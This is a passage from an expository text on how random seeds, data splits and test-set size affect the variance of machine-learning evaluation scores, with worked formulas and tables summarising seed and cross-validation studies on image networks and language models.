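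The expected gap between the best and worst runs grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, it is about 2.3 standard deviations for 5 runs, 3.5 for 16 and 7.7 for 10,000. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The gap of 1.82 points is close to the 1.77 expected under a normal distribution, so there was nothing special about the extreme seeds. But a researcher who kept the best one could report an improvement that Picard says many reviewers would accept.

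Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this idea with 60,000 runs of a similar network, and the results don't support it for networks trained to convergence, where further training no longer helps. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Scores on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, but Jordan estimates that the networks' true accuracies, on the whole population of such images, had a standard deviation of only 0.03. With 4 epochs of training instead of 64, the estimate was 0.52, so an undertrained network can really be better or worse than others trained the same way.

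The next table compares the spread between runs with the binomial standard error for test sets of 10,000 images (CIFAR-10) and 50,000 images (ImageNet). The last column is the ratio of the two variances.

| Experiment | Runs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from test-set size | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
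| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 94.42% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Picard, ImageNet, pretrained network | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Summers and Dinneen, ImageNet | 20 | 71.9% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In every row, scores vary less between runs than the size of the test set would suggest, and in four of the six rows the ratio is below one half. This fits the ranking from the five-task experiment, although the ratio clearly depends on the network and the length of training. Picard's ImageNet runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably understate the variation from training from scratch.

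The spread between runs is smaller because the test images stay the same. An image that every network gets wrong lowers every score equally and adds nothing to the differences between them. Only the images that some runs get right and others get wrong contribute. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and the errors on different images are independent of one another, the variance between runs is

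$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

For two-class tasks, Jordan derived a simpler rule. If the average error rate is $e$, the variance between runs is about $e/(2n)$, roughly half the binomial variance when errors are rare. The rule assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30% of them label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. The rule closely matched results on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes.

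### Language models

Most of these measurements come from image networks that are small by current standards. The text tasks in the five-task experiment used BERT, a pretrained model from 2018 that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on specific tasks. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Jordan attributes only 0.21 points to real differences in quality for the smaller model, but 2.08 for the larger. Almost all of the larger model's spread therefore came from real differences, and a researcher who trained it several times and kept the best run would have ended up with a better model.

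Repeating the pretraining itself takes far more computation. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including existing runs, they had ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the grouping of text into batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

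Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size. Their scores were more than two standard deviations from the average, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss during training. This resembles the older results on images, where most runs were close together and a few went wrong.

The individual answers were much less stable than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy but get different questions right, as the image networks of Summers and Dinneen did. The internal features of fine-tuned models can be just as unstable. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in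 Activation Geometry* (2026) cites an experiment in which the feature with the largest effect ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (*Signal and Noise*, 2025) looked for a way to estimate this noise without repeated pretraining. They trained ten models of a billion weights with different initial weights and ten more with different data orders. They also scored checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A single model's score varies a lot between checkpoints. On a benchmark of school science questions, the scores of one model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points.

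Benchmarks with noisy scores between checkpoints mostly also had noisy scores between seeds. Noise over the final checkpoints accounted for 82% of the variation across benchmarks in noise from initial weights, and 86% in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the final checkpoints to measure noise, because this takes no extra training. This is a sensible way to find unreliable benchmarks, but it is less useful for judging a particular run. The checkpoints all come from the same training history, so they can't be used to tell whether another seed would have avoided a loss spike.

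Both 2025 studies support the earlier finding that seeds usually move a score only a little. They don't test whether the choice of data matters more, because every model answered the same questions. The models were also small. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the computation required. The largest repeated pretraining they mention is a set of ten 7-billion-weight models, whose checkpoints are not public.

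## What does averaging over seeds remove, and what does only a new split remove?

Averaging scores from five runs partly cancels the errors that differ from run to run, but an error that all the runs share stays in the average, even with more runs. Five runs with different seeds on one split use the same training data and test items, so some of their error can't cancel. How much error remains for this reason depends on how strongly the scores are correlated.

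### The variance of an average of correlated scores

Let $E_1,\dots,E_K$ be the scores from $K$ runs. Suppose each has variance $V$ over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment, and any two have correlation $\rho$, so the covariance of any pair is $\rho V$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With $K$ scores there are $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by $K$ to get the average divides its variance by $K^2$:

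$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_k\Big)=\frac{KV+K(K-1)\rho V}{K^2}=V\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

When $\rho$ is 0, this is $V/K$, the usual formula for independent scores. When $\rho$ is 1, all the scores move together and their average varies as much as a single score. In between, more runs shrink the term $(1-\rho)/K$ towards zero but leave the term $\rho$ unchanged.

Dividing $V$ by the variance of the average gives the gain from averaging, which is the number of independent scores that would do equally well:

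$$G_K=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

As $K$ grows, the gain approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between scores | Gain from 5 runs | Gain from 20 runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the fifteen runs after the fifth add almost nothing.

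Eve and colleagues credit the variance formula to a 2003 paper by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio. The formula assumes only that all scores have the same variance and all pairs of scores have the same correlation, so it applies to any learning procedure and any measure of error. In general, though, nobody can estimate this variance without bias from the scores of a single experiment.

### Shared test-set error and run-specific error

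The formula becomes more useful once it is clear where the correlation comes from. Take the error of a score to be the difference between a model's accuracy on the test set and its true accuracy on the whole population. For runs on one split, Eve and colleagues divide the variance of this error into two parts. The shared test-set error comes from which examples happen to be in the test set, and every run on the split repeats it. The run-specific error comes from which of those examples a particular run gets wrong, and it changes with the seed. If $S$ and $R$ are the standard deviations of the two parts, the average over $K$ seeds has the variance

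$$S^2+\frac{R^2}{K}$$

The correlation between two runs on the same split is then $S^2/(S^2+R^2)$, the shared part as a fraction of the total.

Suppose the shared test-set error is 0.22 percentage points and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.20 points. A researcher who trains with five seeds divides 0.20 by the square root of 5 and reports a standard error of 0.09 points. The actual standard error is $\sqrt{0.22^2+0.09^2}$, or about 0.24 points.

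| Seeds on one split | Standard error calculated from the seeds (points) | Actual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not available | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.22 |

With five seeds, the researcher would report a 95% interval of ±0.18 points when the correct one is ±0.47. With more seeds, the reported interval shrinks towards zero while the correct one hardly changes.

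These numbers are realistic for CIFAR-10. Picard's 500 longer runs had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the binomial standard error at their accuracy was 0.29 points. The binomial variance includes both the error shared across runs and the error specific to each run. If seeds barely change a network's true accuracy, as Jordan found for networks trained to convergence, the variance between runs is almost entirely run-specific error. Subtracting it from the binomial variance leaves a shared error of 0.21 points.

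The same subtraction gives a rough upper limit on how much averaging over seeds can help in other experiments. In Jordan's 60,000 runs, the variance between runs was 0.42 of the binomial variance, so about 58% of the test error was shared. Averaging over an unlimited number of seeds would then help only as much as making the test set 1.7 times as large (1/0.58). For Summers and Dinneen's networks, the limit is about 4 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 times on ImageNet.

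Run-specific error can also be the larger part of the total. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with one recipe, using different seeds but the same data and the same 1,000-item benchmark. The seed set the initial values of some added weights and the order of the examples. A benchmark of that size implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. If both figures are on the same scale, one run has a total error of about ±7.6 points, and averaging five seeds reduces it to ±4.6. Extra seeds help a lot here, but they can't bring the error below ±3.4.

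The discussion so far leaves out the training data. Every run on a fixed split uses the same training set, and a different one would have produced models with a different true accuracy. The next table shows how each design affects the four parts of the error in using a score to estimate how good the learning procedure is.

| Part of the error | New seeds on one split | New split and new seed for each run |
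|---|---|---|
| Shared test-set error | stays the same | shrinks, but not to zero |
| Run-specific test error | shrinks as 1/K | shrinks as 1/K |
| Effect of the seed on true accuracy | shrinks as 1/K | shrinks as 1/K |
| Effect of the training set on true accuracy | stays the same | shrinks, but not to zero |

### Why new splits help, and where the help ends

Two runs have correlated scores because they are tested on some of the same items and tend to fail on the same ones. With a fixed split, any two runs share all their test items. With random splits that hold out 20% of the data, two test sets share 20% of their items on average. Eve and colleagues show that the correlation between two scores is approximately the fraction of test items they share multiplied by the correlation between the two models' errors on the same item. There is also a small extra term because an item in one run's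 test set may be in the other run's training set.

In the example of 1,000 photographs, each run tests on 200 of them. At 95% accuracy, one run has a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. We assume two models' errors on the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, and we ignore the small extra term.

| Design | Test items in common | Correlation between scores | Standard error, 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
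|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds on one split | 100% | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| New random split each time | 20% | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Five runs on new splits do better here than any number of seeds on one split. Five-fold cross-validation, also with five runs, does slightly better still, at 0.69 points, because its test sets don't overlap.

Nadeau and Bengio suggested a simpler approximation, in which the correlation between scores from different splits equals the test fraction. This would be exact if the models' errors didn't depend on the training set, so that every model failed on the same items. With a test fraction of 20%, averaging over splits could then reduce the variance at most fivefold, and five splits would bring it within a factor of two of its minimum. Real models disagree about individual items, which lowers the correlation and makes it worthwhile to use more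 than five splits.

Reshuffling can't remove every error because all the splits come from the same data. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates the variance of a cross-validation estimate into sampling variance, which comes from the random draw of the dataset, and split noise, which comes from how the researcher divides it. Sampling variance is the same for every design with the same training-set size, and repeating the splits reduces only split noise. If the 1,000 photographs happen to be easier than most, every division of them will give scores that are too high.

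### Twenty seeds against twenty splits

Eve and colleagues compared the two designs using 20 training runs for each. They generated regression data in which the target is an exact linear function of five random inputs, and gave each design 100 training items and 25 test items. In one design they split the data once and trained 20 times with different random states, and in the other they drew 20 random splits and trained once on each. They subtracted each model's error on 100,000 further items, which is very close to its true error, from its test error to isolate the error due to the small test set. They then averaged the result over the 20 runs and measured how much this average varied across 1,000 repetitions with new data.

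They used several learning procedures, which differ in how much chance there is in training:

- ridge regression, a linear method that gives the same result every time;
- ExtraTrees, which averages 200 randomised decision trees;
- a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units;
- random features, a linear method applied to 50 randomly chosen transformations of the inputs.

| Procedure | Run-specific share of the test error variance | Gain from 20 seeds, by the formula | Gain from 20 seeds, measured | Gain from 20 splits, measured | Factor by which new splits cut the standard deviation |
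|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

For the neural network, 55% of the variance is run-specific and 45% is shared, so the correlation between runs is 0.45. The formula then predicts a gain of $20/(1+19\times0.45)=2.1$, which matches the experiment. Ridge regression produces the same model in all 20 runs, so its correlation is 1 and its gain is exactly 1. The agreement is partly guaranteed by arithmetic, because the run-specific share and the gain come from the same runs, but it confirms that the formula describes this experiment well.

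The neural network's gain was 1.9 with five seeds and only 2.1 with 20. Five new splits gave it a gain of 4.0.

The reductions in standard deviation in the last column are similar for all the procedures, at factors of 1.7 to 2.0, or about 3 to 4 in variance. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, has a factor of 1.7. Procedures with a lot of run-specific error benefit from averaging over seeds, but they benefit even more from averaging over splits, which reduces both run-specific and shared error. This experiment used very small samples of simulated data without noise. Eve and colleagues didn't run the fixed-split design on real data.

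### The sample gain on tissue images and reviews

To express the benefit of cross-validation in familiar units, Eve and colleagues define the "sample gain". It is the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give as little variance as $K$ splits do:

$$\text{sample gain}=\frac{\text{size of the single test set with the same variance}}{\text{size of the test set in each split}}$$

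If 20 splits with 100 test images each together have a sample gain of 8, they are as precise as one test on 800 images. When the variance of a single test is inversely proportional to its size, the sample gain equals the gain $G_K$ from the formula above.

Measuring it takes far more data than a small study would have, so Eve and colleagues imitated small studies inside large datasets. PatchCamelyon contains small images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to say whether the centre of each contains cancer. They kept 244,912 images aside to measure each model's true accuracy. From the remaining 50,000 they drew 500 images at a time and treated them as the whole dataset of an imaginary study. For each of 20 random splits, they trained a network on 300 images, used 100 to choose the best saved version and tested it on the last 100. They repeated this 50 times for each of four networks pretrained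 on ImageNet.

The second dataset is Yelp reviews, and the task is to predict the number of stars from the text. Each imaginary study had 1,250 reviews, 250 of them for testing. The fine-tuned models were BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (a similar model pretrained on many languages) and Qwen3-0.6B, a newer and larger language model.

| Dataset | Model | Sample gain, 5 splits | Sample gain, 20 splits | 95% interval, 20 splits |
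|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 5.7–11.9 |
| Tissue images | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.4–12.2 |
| Tissue images | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 7.9–16.7 |
| Tissue images | ViT-B/16 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 5.7–13.9 |
| Reviews | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | 5.2–11.1 |
| Reviews | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | 7.9–16.7 |
| Reviews | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.3–9.8 |

For DenseNet121, 500 images were as useful as a single test on about 780, more images than the study contained. This is because each image is used to test several different models, and averaging over them also cancels much of the run-specific error.

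These figures are imprecise. Two of the gains from five splits are larger than 5, which the formula allows only if the errors on different splits are negatively correlated, so they are probably noise. Eve and colleagues found in simulations that estimates from 50 repetitions tend to be 3% to 14% too high, and that the method's 95% intervals contain the right value about 90% of the time. ViT-B/16 barely learned the task, reaching at most 59% accuracy, and they include it as an example of a procedure that often fails.

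The experiments on simulated data continued to 200 splits. Ridge regression and ExtraTrees levelled off at gains of about 5, matching the simple approximation for a test fraction of 20%. The neural network reached 9.9 and random features 14.8, and their gains kept growing noticeably until about 100 splits. Neural networks therefore benefit more from extra splits than stable methods do, although each extra split also takes more computation for them than for the other methods.

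Repeated five-fold cross-validation gave similar gains to random splitting after 20 runs. Stratifying, which keeps class proportions the same in every split, had no clear effect for the three convolutional networks but halved the variance of a single accuracy score for ViT-B/16. Eve and colleagues recommend it for every classification task because it takes no extra training. Retuning the neural network with a grid search inside each split raised its gain from 6.8 to 14.2, because different splits led to different settings and so to more varied models.

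### How many splits are enough?

A researcher with one small dataset can't measure the sample gain but can estimate whether more splits are likely to help. After three splits, some items will have been in two of the test sets. Eve and colleagues calculate the correlation between the two models' losses on these items and multiply it by the test fraction. The result, which they call the "redundancy", estimates the part of the correlation between scores that comes from testing the same items. Substituting it for $\rho$ in the gain formula gives an approximate forecast of the gain.

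Across 36 combinations of network, training size and error measure on the tissue images, higher redundancy after three splits went with a lower gain (rank correlation −0.90). In a simulated test of 12,150 runs, with a design fixed in advance, no run in the highest third for redundancy came from a setting with a gain of 8 or more from 20 splits. A high value is therefore a good reason to stop adding splits. A low value is weaker evidence, since only about a third of the runs in the lowest third had gains of 7 or more. The method needs at least about 20 labelled items, and it doesn't work for ROC-AUC, which depends on pairs of items rather than on each item separately.

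Extra splits help less when the dataset is tiny. In simulations with 5 to 10 training items, 20 splits gave gains of only 2.2 to 4.0, because each item strongly influenced the models trained on it, which makes the extra term in the correlation large.

### A ranking that changes with more splits

Repeated splitting can also change which method appears better. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on studies with 3,000 training reviews each. Averaged over 1,000 models of each kind, BERT's true accuracy was 0.56 points higher. Yet XLM-RoBERTa usually won on a single split, with BERT first in only 24% of the 50 repetitions. With a larger test set, BERT came first in at most 18%.

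XLM-RoBERTa was usually slightly better than BERT but occasionally failed badly. A single split seldom includes one of these failures, so the model that wins more often tends to come out ahead. An average over 20 splits usually includes some, and it put BERT first in 56% of the repetitions, up from 24%. That is still only slightly better than chance, because the difference between the models was small.

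Whether BERT is the better choice depends on the use. Someone who will train once and can check the result might prefer XLM-RoBERTa and retrain if it fails, while someone who trains many models automatically would care about the average. The experiment changed the split and the seed together, so it can't separate failures caused by the training data from failures caused by the seed. If the seed caused them, averaging over seeds on one split would have revealed them too.

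The benefit was clearer on the tissue images with 400 training images. DenseNet121 was 3.6 points more accurate than WideResNet101, and the two were ranked correctly in 72% of the repetitions with one split and in all of them with 20 splits. DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 were only 0.34 points apart, and using 20 splits instead of one raised the share of correct rankings from 46% to 70%.

Getting the order right is easier than proving it from one study. Eve and colleagues took 14 tissue-image comparisons with a real difference and applied a significance test that corrects for the overlap between splits. In nine of them, the test missed the difference in all 50 repetitions with 20 splits. In the best cases, it detected the difference only about 30% of the time.

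In a simulated task, ranking ExtraTrees with 2, 20 and 200 trees correctly 95% of the time took about a tenth as much data with ten splits as with a single split, and about a ninetieth as much with 100 splits. The correct order in this task is known and stays the same for any amount of data, whereas on the tissue images DenseNet121 was better than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images and worse with 240.

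### What the sample gain leaves out

The sample gain covers only the error from having a limited test set. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true accuracy before measuring the variance, which also removes the effect of the training data on the models' accuracy. A researcher who wants to know a learning procedure's average accuracy has to include that effect.

Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between raw scores from different splits is typically ten to a thousand times as large as it is after the subtraction, because all the models in a study learn from overlapping data and are good or bad together. So a sample gain of 8 means that the raw cross-validation average is eight times as precise an estimate of the average true accuracy of the 20 models the researcher happened to train, not of the procedure's performance.

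The evidence is also narrow. The real-data experiments cover two domains, with at most 800 training images or 3,000 training reviews, because the method needs a very large dataset to provide the true accuracies. The simulations include random noise in the targets but not the systematic labelling mistakes that non-experts or automatic rules can introduce. The results therefore apply most directly to small studies, such as those in medical imaging, and provide little evidence about training on a million images.

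### How much computation a better average takes

Bouthillier and colleagues compared seeds and splits on real deep-learning tasks, the five described in the previous section. Their standard of comparison was what they call the ideal estimator. For each of $k$ scores it draws a new split and new seeds, and tunes the hyperparameters again. The cheaper alternative is to tune once and reuse the settings. They tried three versions of this cheaper design:

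- a new weight initialization for every run and everything else fixed;
- a new data split for every run and everything else fixed;
- a new split and new seeds for every source of randomness except tuning.

They repeated each version 20 times, with up to 100 runs per repetition, and measured how much its average varied. They then asked how many ideal repetitions would have given the same precision.

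| What changes from run to run | Worth how many ideal repetitions, after up to 100 runs | Computing time for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight initialization | at most about 2 | 21 hours |
| Data split | about 2 to 10, depending on the task | 21 hours |
| Everything except tuning | about 2 to 100, depending on the task | 21 hours |
| Everything, including tuning (ideal) | 100 | 1,070 hours |

Training 100 times on one split with different initial weights may therefore be no more informative than repeating the whole experiment twice. By the gain formula, a limit of 2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between runs. Among the low-compute designs, changing everything except tuning performed best, and on the protein task it matched the ideal estimator. Bouthillier and colleagues suspect this was because tuning added little variance on that task. On other tasks it was worth as few as 2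 complete repetitions, so repeating the tuning can still matter.

Using a new split for each run makes the average score more precise, even though it adds randomness. When the split stays the same, the scores are close together but all off in the same direction. A new split for each run spreads the scores more widely around the right value, and averaging then removes more of the error. Bouthillier and colleagues checked this by separating the total error of each design into bias and variance. The bias, which comes from reusing settings tuned for one split, was about the same for all three low-compute designs. The variance was lowest in the design that varied the most between runs, and its scores were also much less correlated.

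The variance of the ideal estimator falls as $1/k$ because Bouthillier and colleagues define the target as the average over all possible splits of the dataset in hand. If the target is instead performance on the whole population, the sampling variance of the dataset remains, so a design equivalent to 100 ideal repetitions is not equivalent to 100 new datasets.

### Changing the split and the seed together

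The practical remedy is to draw a new split whenever the seed changes. A researcher who can afford five final runs would:

1. tune the hyperparameters once;
2. draw five random divisions of the data, stratified by class if the task is classification;
3. train once on each division with a new seed;
4. report the average of the five scores, stating that the split changed along with the seed.

Changing the split for each of five runs takes the same number of training runs as using five seeds on one split. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the simplest way to vary every source of randomness is to leave all seeds unfixed. They prefer to set and record a separate seed for each source in every run, because a researcher can then give two methods the same splits.

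When the official test set has to stay fixed, reshuffling only the training and validation data averages out some of the effect of the training data, but none of the error from testing every run on the same examples.

A very large test set can make new splits unnecessary, because the shared test-set error can't be larger than the binomial standard error. At 95% accuracy, that limit is 0.22 points for 10,000 test items, 0.10 for 50,000 and 0.02 for a million. Beyond 10,000 items, more test data helps little in measuring a difference of one point, but even 50,000 items are too few to measure a difference of 0.1 points.

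The training set has to be large as well. In the experiment on tissue images, Eve and colleagues measured accuracy on 244,912 images, so the error from the finite test set was at most about 0.1 points. They trained each pair of networks on 50 different small datasets and recorded the difference in accuracy, averaged over 20 models of each kind. The standard deviation of this difference was about 3 points with 24 training images and between 0.4 and 0.7 points with 640. A researcher with a huge test set but only a few hundred training images should still vary the training data.

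When both sets are large, as in ImageNet, a fixed split is probably good enough for differences of half a point or more, and the remaining reason to repeat a run is to see how much the seed matters. It can still matter a lot, as it did for the larger BERT model in Jordan's fine-tuning experiment, where almost all the variation came from real differences in quality between runs. Averaging over seeds would reduce that variation, but more test data wouldn't.

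## How well can each design measure its own uncertainty?

Using a new split for each run usually gives a more precise average than using new seeds on one split. But researchers also have to estimate how precise the average is from the scores of one experiment. A fixed split has an advantage here because it gives a simple, valid interval for a narrow question, the accuracy of one trained model, whereas the uncertainty of a cross-validation average is hard to estimate.

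### An interval for one trained model

Suppose a researcher uses only the training and validation sets to train a network, tune it and decide when to stop. The network is then fixed during testing, so the loss on one test item does not affect the loss on another. The standard error of the average loss is therefore the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the number of items. For accuracy, this is the binomial formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, but the method also works for other scores that average over items, such as squared error. If the test set is reasonably large, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average give a valid 95% interval for any kind of model.

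The interval applies only to the tested model, but people often retrain on all the data and use the new model instead. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least squares, the interval is slightly too narrow for the retrained model, although the effect in their simulations was too small to be a major worry.

The same method works for several seeds. Each test item is scored by the share of models that got it right, so an item that four of five models got right scores 0.8. The standard deviation of these scores, divided by the square root of the number of items, is a valid standard error for the average accuracy of those five models. In the previous section's five-seed example, this method would give the correct standard error of about 0.24 points, whereas the spread between seeds alone gave 0.09. It needs only the saved predictions and no extra training.

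### What the spread over seeds measures

In the earlier example, five runs on one split average 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points and a standard error of 0.13. The standard deviation suggests that another run will typically score about 0.3 points above or below the average. The standard error estimates how far the average of these five runs is from the average of an unlimited number of runs on the same split.

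With 500 runs, the standard deviation would still be about 0.30, but the standard error would fall to 0.013. If the 0.3 in "95.0 ± 0.3" is the standard error of five runs, their standard deviation is about 0.67, not 0.3.

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. The next table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, as they roughly did in Picard's 10,000 runs, and that the measured standard deviation is 0.30 points in each case.

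| Seeds | 95% range for the true standard deviation | Correct 95% interval for the average | How often ±1.96 standard errors contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16–1.89 | ±0.75 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.18–0.86 | ±0.37 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.21–0.55 | ±0.21 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.23–0.44 | ±0.14 | 94% |

With three seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. To allow for this uncertainty, correct 95% confidence intervals use Student's t-distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five.

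The normal distribution is a poor assumption when some runs fail completely. If one run in ten fails, five seeds will include no failures 59% of the time, and the researcher will then report too small a spread and too high an average. Two of the ten largest language models that van der Wal and colleagues trained had unusual scores, so such failures aren't limited to small networks.

Neither the test-set interval nor the spread over seeds measures how much the results would change with a new training set. In a simulation for *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) fitted linear regressions with 30 inputs to ten independent training sets, tested each on its own independent test set, and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. When they treated all the test errors as independent, the estimated variance was much too small, even with the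 larger samples they tried, because errors within a test set come from the same model and are correlated.

An estimate that included these correlations was accurate, but it needs several independent training sets, and a fixed split has only one.

### Why cross-validation scores depend on one another

Cross-validation does use several training sets, but they aren't independent. In the example of 1,000 photographs and five folds, the errors are related in three ways:

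- All 200 photographs in a fold are tested on the same model. If that model is poor, errors become more likely on all of them.
- Any two models have 600 of their 800 training photographs in common, so they tend to make similar mistakes.
- Each photograph tests one model and helps to train the other four. If fold one contains many mislabelled photographs, the first model scores badly on them and the other four models learn from them.

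Bengio and Grandvalet showed that three numbers are enough to describe all of this. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the error on a single item, $\omega$ the covariance between the errors on two items in the same fold, and $\gamma$ the covariance between the errors on two items in different folds. With $n$ items and $m$ items in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

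For the photographs, this is $0.001\sigma^2+0.199\omega+0.8\gamma$. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of all 1,000 errors by the square root of 1,000, which keeps the first term and assumes that the other two are zero. Even if $\omega$ and $\gamma$ are each only a thousandth of $\sigma^2$, the true variance is about twice the usual estimate.

### Why no unbiased estimate exists

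An obvious solution would be to estimate $\omega$ and $\gamma$ from the errors as well. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that this can't work in general. Their theorem is that no estimator based on the errors from one run of k-fold cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data. The proof is short enough to sketch:

1. The variance is a combination of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, so an unbiased estimator has to be built from products of two errors. Any other terms would add quantities that don't belong in the variance.
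2. There are only three kinds of product. If $\mu$ is the true average error, the square of one error averages $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, a product of errors from the same fold averages $\omega+\mu^2$, and a product of errors from different folds averages $\gamma+\mu^2$.
3. To get the right variance, the estimator has to give these three kinds total weights of $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. For the photographs, they are 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8.
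4. The $\mu^2$ terms have to cancel out, which requires the weights to add up to 0. But they add up to 1, so no such estimator exists.

Cross-validation gives one average, and a researcher can't calculate the spread of a single number. In ordinary statistics, this problem is solved by independent observations, which have zero covariances, but here the covariances are unknown. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same 1,000 photographs. The theorem also covers leave-one-out cross-validation and the difference between two methods' scores on the same folds.

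Despite the theorem, a biased estimate may be close enough in practice, so the size of the bias matters. Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three terms for linear regression with ten folds. With small samples, $\gamma$ contributed a lot to the variance. With larger samples, the models were almost identical across training sets, and nearly all the variance came from $\sigma^2$. But when 5% of the data were extreme points, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$, even with 20 training examples per weight. The usual estimate can therefore be badly wrong when the model depends heavily on which examples it is trained on.

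### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

Researchers who want an error bar anyway have to assume a value for the correlation. The most common choice is Nadeau and Bengio's approximation from the previous section, which sets the correlation equal to the test fraction (0.2 for the photographs), as if every model failed on the same items.

The approximation leads to a simple correction. When scores have a correlation of $\rho$, their sample variance $s^2$ is too small by a factor of $1-\rho$ on average, because the part they have in common doesn't show up as a difference between them. Combining this with the variance formula for correlated scores gives, for $K$ splits,

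$$\text{variance of the average}\approx\Big(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2$$

The usual formula includes only the $1/K$ term. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each split uses 800 photographs for training and 200 for testing.

| Random splits | Standard error without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
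| 20 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

A researcher could make the uncorrected standard error as small as desired by running more splits on the same 1,000 photographs, but the corrected one can't go below 0.75 points.

The approximation can be wrong in either direction for neural networks. It implies smaller sample gains than Eve and colleagues measured on tissue images and reviews. But it also ignores that models trained on overlapping data tend to be good or bad together, which matters when estimating how well the procedure would do with new training sets. Bates and colleagues object that such corrections use only the sample size and summary statistics of the errors, so they don't measure the covariance that causes the problem.

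### Which error does cross-validation estimate?

A confidence interval must also be for a specific quantity, such as the true error of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least squares with a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of this error, so it reveals little about that particular model.

This is because, by a classical property of least squares, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted line. The true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. So if another researcher collected new outcomes for the same inputs and cross-validated on those, the result would estimate the error of the first researcher's model just as well.

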